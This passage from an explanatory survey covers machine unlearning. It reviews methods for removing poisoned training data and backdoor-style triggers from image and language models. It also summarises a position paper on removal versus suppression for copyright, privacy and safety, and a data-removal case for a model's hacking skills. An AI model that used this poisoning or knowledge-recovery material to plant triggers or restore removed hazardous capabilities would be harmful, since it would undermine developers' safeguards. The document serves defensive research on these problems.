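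The other explanation is that training on clean data moves the model in the wrong direction to undo the poison. Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean picture, and the poison brightened it. A linear model trained on the poisoned data learns a weight for that pixel. The gradient for this weight multiplies each clean picture's error by 0, so further training on clean pictures never corrects the weight, unless the training also penalises large weights. The correction needed is *orthogonal* (at right angles) to any change that the clean data can produce. The group tested this idea with linear regression on 10,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 features, of which only the first 50 varied much. The correction that the model needed was almost orthogonal to the gradient from clean data.

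No experiment on a neural network supports either explanation yet. The linear regression experiment used indiscriminate poison, the one kind whose damage gradient descent mostly repaired in ResNet-18, so the argument about direction can't apply to neural networks unchanged.

If clean data cannot correct the error, a method has to use the poisoned examples themselves, most directly through gradient ascent. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) attribute gradient ascent's failures to similarity between the forget set and the retain set. Suppose the training data contains four copies of a picture and the developer wants the model to forget two. Raising the loss on two copies cancels the effect of lowering it on the other two, and the model ends up as if it had been trained on none of them.

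A model retrained without a random forget set should be about as accurate on that set as on new examples. For a set of 1,000 examples, the paper's bound puts the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more at most at about 1.3%. Forcing accuracy on the forget set far down therefore takes the model past the retrained model it should match. In some logistic regression problems, mixing gradient ascent and descent moves the model away from the retrained one from the start, so stopping early doesn't help.

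The group also tested gradient ascent, alone and combined with descent, on ResNet-9. They judged the results using the comparison *Attribute-to-Delete* introduced, against 100 retrained networks. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Some seemed to succeed at forgetting ten random pictures, but the missing targets problem again makes it hard to choose the right learning rate and stopping point.

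This argument applies less well to poison, since the developer wants the poisoned behaviour to disappear. But the targeted and Gaussian poisons in the image tests keep their correct labels and look much like ordinary pictures. Raising the loss on them probably makes the model worse at classifying ordinary pictures too, which would fit its 62.1% accuracy after gradient ascent was used to remove Gaussian poison.

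### When the developer finds only part of the poison

SSD had a better record before this test. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers have found only some of the bad data. Retraining is then no longer a reliable standard, because the new model is still trained on the undiscovered poison. When 500 pictures in CIFAR-10 carried a small trigger pattern, retraining didn't help until the developer had found at least 80% of them. SSD removed the trigger's effect with only 10% identified, but accuracy fell by about nine points. SSD failed completely when the bad data had swapped labels, such as cats and dogs labelled as each other.

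Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improved on SSD with a steadier estimate of which parameters matter to the poison and a rule for when to stop. Their method repaired 93.7% of the poison's effect, averaged over cases in which the developer knew between 10% and 100% of the poison, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. Potion lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and SSD by 5.7. Given a single poisoned example, Potion still repaired 68% of the effect.

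These results show that "unlearning fails to remove poison" is too broad, but they don't overturn the ICLR result, because the poisons were different. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried SSD at many settings against Gaussian poison, with every poisoned example identified, and it failed each time. They attribute this to their attacks being more adversarial. A more specific explanation comes from Goel and colleagues, who found that a trigger depends heavily on a few parameters, which SSD can shrink, while the effect of swapped labels is spread more widely. Gaussian noise differs from image to image, so there is no common pattern for a few parameters to store.

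Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, found the same weakness in Potion, which works on triggers but ruins the model when the bad data is random labelling mistakes. REM adds new neurons to the network, steers the influence of the bad data into them and then deletes those neurons. The researchers multiplied accuracy on the corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones and averaged the products over three kinds of corruption. REM scored 73.4, retraining 48.5, Potion 36.2 and the unchanged model 31.7. REM looks like the most promising of these methods, but the benchmark did not include targeted or Gaussian poison.

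Part of the disagreement is about what the word "unlearning" covers. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence of given examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour of which the developer has only some examples. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour, as it did in the ICLR test. A developer who has identified only some of the poisoned data can also try to find the rest. The method in *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces poisoned training data from as little as one affected test example, and the developer can then retrain without that data.

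All these poisoning experiments used models that are small by current standards, and it isn't obvious whether unlearning would work better or worse on larger ones. Schoepf and colleagues found that methods like SSD worked better and more consistently on a larger image network. The 2026 recovery tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters suggest the opposite, but they tested the removal of facts about invented authors, not poison. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported success depends on how researchers define the target, what data they retain and how they test for recovery. A result for GPT-2 and film reviews is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a much larger model would respond.

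## What the policy paper says unlearning cannot do

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that even an unlearning method that perfectly matched retraining might not give a regulator or a safety team what it wanted. The paper was released in December 2024, revised in October 2025 and presented at NeurIPS 2025 as a position paper. Neel is one of its 37 authors. Eight others share first authorship, and two of them, A. Feder Cooper and Katherine Lee, led the project. The group includes specialists in law and policy as well as computer scientists. The field was growing rapidly when they wrote the paper. In December 2024 they searched for preprints on unlearning and found 810, 428 of them from that year.

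### Removal and suppression

*Removal* means eliminating the effect of chosen training data on a model's parameters. *Suppression* means preventing chosen content from appearing in the model's outputs, whatever the parameters encode. The difference matters less for a classifier, which can only choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "cat" and "dog". A generative model can produce text and pictures that were never in its training data, so researchers began to use "unlearning" for controlling outputs too.

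Retraining from scratch and retraining a single shard in SISA are both removal. Methods with a proof, such as *Descent-to-Delete*, approximate it. Most of what researchers call unlearning in generative models is suppression. These methods either train the model to avoid certain answers or leave it unchanged and put a filter around it. Cooper and colleagues think they arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are more like alignment techniques. They cite in-context unlearning, which Neel helped invent, as an example of suppression through the prompt, and call such mechanisms "generally imprecise".

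The policy paper gives three reasons to doubt that removing information from a model or suppressing its outputs can do what policymakers hope. First, a developer can delete a picture of Spiderman from the training data, but the trained model has no separate entry for Spiderman to delete, as a database would. Second, removing the pictures does not guarantee anything about the model's outputs, because a model trained without them can generalise from the remaining data and still draw someone who looks like Spiderman. Third, suppression is imperfect, because a filter will miss some pictures and cannot control what people do with the ones it lets through.

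Much of this is because a model can infer facts that are not in its training data. Suppose the data mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and elsewhere that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no document contains that fact. Cooper and colleagues call this *latent information*. A developer can search the training data for a particular sentence, but not for everything the sentences imply together.

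### Five mismatches

Suppressing a model's outputs cannot replace removing data where the law requires removal. Suppose a hospital is legally required to remove a patient's record from a model, and it adds a filter that blocks her name. The record still influences the model's parameters and may affect other answers, so the hospital has probably not complied. A filter may be enough if the law only covers what users see.

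Removal cannot replace suppression either. A developer might delete every document that contains a certain phone number, but a model that knows what phone numbers look like could still produce it. For a concept like Spiderman, it is hard even to decide what to delete. If the developer deletes only the copyrighted pictures, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but the model would lose far more than anyone intended. This is also a problem for using retraining as a standard, because researchers can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one only after somebody has chosen the forget set, and that choice is partly arbitrary for such concepts.

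A model's outputs also depend on the prompt. Even if a developer retrains a model without one man's data, the training set may still include many people like him. If a user then enters the man's age and address and asks about his health, the model can combine these details with what it learned from the others and reveal something sensitive about him.

Controlling a model's outputs doesn't control what people do with them. A polite payment reminder is useful to a plumber and to a fraudster posing as one. The words are the same in both cases, so no change to the model could allow one use and prevent the other.

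The remaining mismatch is that unlearning changes more than the developer wants. Removing a set of facts can alter answers to questions that seem unrelated, and a filter for Spiderman may block parodies or other superheroes in similar colours.

Better algorithms may reduce these side effects and make removal more efficient. But even a perfectly retrained model can draw inferences, and people can misuse its outputs, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on how good current methods are.

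### Copyright

American copyright law protects a work's expression, such as a particular drawing, but not the ideas or facts in it. An output can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to protected expression, though fair use may cover it, for instance if it is a parody. Courts decide these questions case by case, without a formula.

Suppression can make infringing outputs rarer, but a technique that blocks pictures resembling one image of Mickey Mouse may miss those resembling another. A filter also has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the developer probably has to train it on pictures of Spiderman. The developer may then have removed the character from the model but not from the whole system.

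CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, is the best evidence that removal can fail. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs of him, for example from Disney World. When a user asks for "Mickey Mouse", the model can draw something that a court might find substantially similar to the character. CommonCanvas is in effect a model retrained without the infringing pictures, so even retraining, the standard that unlearning methods try to match, would not have solved the problem.

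A company might also argue in court that an artist's work did not cause its model to produce similar pictures, because a model retrained without the work still produces them. Cooper and colleagues reject this reasoning because copies or derivative works may remain in the data. If the retrained model instead produces different pictures, that is weak evidence that the work caused the similarity, since two models trained on the same data can give quite different outputs. Retraining many times to average out this randomness, as *Attribute-to-Delete* did, would be far too expensive for a large generative model.

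### Privacy

Privacy law comes closer to requiring removal. California gives businesses 45 days, extendable to 90, to respond to a deletion request, and retraining a large model for every request in that time is hardly practical. Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models. Regulators can also use the much blunter remedy of making a company delete the whole model.

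If a person objects that a company used her data without consent, removing that data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about her from data the company used properly. But the company first has to find her data and decide what counts as hers. If she wants her pictures removed, for example, it has to decide whether that includes family photographs and pictures where she is only in the background.

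Suppression fits other parts of privacy law better. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should hide certain search results from users in the member states, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. A filter on a model's outputs similarly hides information without deleting it. Suppression can also be more suitable for inferences, because there may be no record to delete. But the company may have to keep the private information so that the filter can recognise it, which is also a problem with in-context unlearning.

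### Safety

Safety researchers worry that a general-purpose model could help people without expert knowledge make weapons or attack computer systems. An international scientific report for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit suggested that unlearning could help remove such capabilities. Cooper and colleagues accept that developers can remove some training data that is dangerous in itself, but a model can also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless material. They point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for some toxic molecules, and removing all of it would make the model much less useful. A user can also put removed information back by including it in the prompt.

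Researchers often test unlearning for safety with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions don't show how well a model would reason about information a user supplies. Researchers have also often recovered hazardous knowledge from models that had supposedly unlearned it.

The danger of an answer depends on who receives it. Someone who already has most of a harmful plan may need only one ordinary fact, which the model would rightly give to a student. The same difficulty arises with models that suggest new drugs. These models are meant to reduce the expertise that drug discovery requires, and finding out whether a suggested molecule is beneficial or harmful can take laboratory experiments and human trials.

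A recent release gives some idea of how much a developer can achieve by removing data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 with a plan to publish the parameters by 4 November. It wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

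| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cut doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. This met Moonshot's own aim. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, as one would expect if hacking skill comes largely from general programming skill.

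Another possible explanation is that leaving material out of post-training would not undo anything K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. Either way, the example is about choosing data before a round of training, which is easier than removing its influence afterwards.

### Reasonable best efforts

Cooper and colleagues want researchers to stop making general claims for unlearning and to test particular methods against particular laws. They recommend evaluating whole systems, including filters, and suggest that suppression may deserve more attention because it is often what people really want. Open-weight models are harder to deal with because the company that releases one cannot build a filter into it, so whoever runs the model has to add one.

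They advise policymakers to treat unlearning as one tool among others, such as licences and acceptable-use policies, and not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare generative AI with the personal computer, which nobody can make incapable of every harmful use without losing what makes it valuable. They contrast the computer with a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can do little besides make toast.

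The policy paper also calls for courts and regulators to judge companies by "reasonable best efforts". For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove specific training data and suppress related outputs. If the company did this, the regulator would not seek a massive fine just because the model still produced something similar.

This is sensible, but it leaves open how good the result has to be. For privacy, Cooper and colleagues suggest looking at how hard it is to extract the suppressed information, but they don't set a threshold. The choice of test matters, as the poisoning study showed, because a company could make an honest effort, pass a weak membership test and still leave the influence of the deleted data in place.

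Cooper and colleagues also predict that technical solutions are unlikely to improve significantly soon. The mismatches don't depend on this prediction, which new research can disprove more easily than any other part of the paper.

### What Neel has said himself

Neel gave his own views in Axios' *Machine forgetting* (January 2024), eleven months before the policy paper. He called retraining basically a "non-starter" because of its cost. He said, "For simple models, we know how to do unlearning and have rigorous guarantees." For more complex models, he said there was no consensus on a single best method and that there might never be one.

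He also thought that the right standard depends on the case, and that the person requesting deletion might have to negotiate it with the model's owner. For copyright, it might be enough to stop a model from reproducing a work word for word, even if someone could still tell the work was in the training data. In the policy paper's terms, this means accepting suppression where removal is unnecessary. The paper he later co-signed is more demanding because it stresses that an output can infringe copyright without being an exact copy.

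Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University gave the strongest warning in the Axios article. He said there were no workable methods for unlearning information with potentially catastrophic security consequences, and that policymakers should assume mature unlearning technology does not yet exist. Neel said only that some uses of unlearning are not "end-of-the-world" cases. His 2024 interview with Harvard Business School, "How to Make AI 'Forget' All the Private Data It Shouldn't Have", was also about privacy.

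Neel seems to have said little in public about AI safety as such. His lab's mission statement includes safety among its aims, and he co-wrote the poisoning paper, which discusses removing harmful knowledge. The policy paper's section on weapons and misuse is the fullest treatment of the subject he has co-written, but the paper has 37 authors, so it is poor evidence of his own views.

### Replies from law and policy

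In "Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation" (2025), Marino, Kurmanji and Lane examine how unlearning might help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. They agree that current methods often fall short, but see the gaps as research problems for computer scientists to solve. Their view responds to the policy paper's pessimism about technical progress, but does not address the objections that would apply even to a perfectly retrained model.

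In "Forget Me Not" (*Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*), Jevan Hutson, Jay Conrad and Cedric Whitney ask whether unlearning could make the right to delete personal data meaningful for AI. They agree that the usual deletion methods assume data is stored in rows. But they see the right as protecting people's control over their personal information, so removal has value even if the model could infer the same facts from other sources, because the company has stopped using data that the person wanted back. This partly answers the objection that removal guarantees nothing about outputs, but only where the goal is control over the data.

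The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit organisation, brought researchers and data protection regulators together in July 2025. The speakers included two of the policy paper's first authors, Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu. According to *Highlights from FPF's July 2025 Technologist Roundtable*, how well a technique works depends on the goal. This supports the policy paper's call to test methods against specific aims, but it does not answer any of the paper's objections.

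### Building deletion into training

Pratyush Maini, another speaker at the roundtable, later co-wrote a technical reply, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). It describes a model that keeps what it learns from different sources partly separate from the start. In the main experiment, each modified layer has 500 shared neurons, which are active for every document, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Every Wikipedia article activates its own fixed set of 100 sinks, which a random number generator chooses using the article's title.

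Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in that article's sinks, because training on other articles seldom overwrites them there. Once a fact is in the sinks, training does little to store it in the shared neurons as well. Facts that appear in many articles are stored in the shared neurons. To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on about six million articles. After unlearning, it behaved much like a model retrained without the target articles. It lost facts that only those articles contained but kept facts it could learn or infer from others. NPO and gradient ascent, by contrast, damaged related knowledge about as quickly as they removed the target. In a separate experiment with the Harry Potter books, the text was about as hard to recover from the unlearned model as from a model never trained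 on the books. The design didn't make the model noticeably worse at ordinary language tasks. It averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model.

These results largely answer the objection about unintended consequences. They also weaken the objection that a model is not a database, since the developer can now switch off what the model learned from a particular source. But the developer has to define the sources before training, so the method cannot fix existing models. Nobody knows yet how to handle a request that doesn't match a predefined source. Ghosal and colleagues did not test much larger models or the effect of post-training.

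Switching off the sinks also leaves the parameters unchanged, so someone with a copy of the model could switch the sinks back on. By the policy paper's definitions, the method tested is closer to suppression than to removal. The developer can instead set the sinks' parameters to zero permanently, but articles share sinks. Each article uses 1.25% of the pool, so zeroing the sinks of 100 random articles would erase about 72% of the pool, along with much of what the model had learned from all the other articles. A company with thousands of deletion requests therefore could not use permanent zeroing to fulfill them.

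The method does not prevent inference either, because it imitates retraining, and a retrained model can infer things too. Keeping that ability is useful when somebody wants to delete one article without damaging the model's general knowledge, but it is a serious limitation for safety. If a model acquires a dangerous capability by combining many harmless documents, that capability is likely to be in the shared neurons, which this kind of unlearning does not change.
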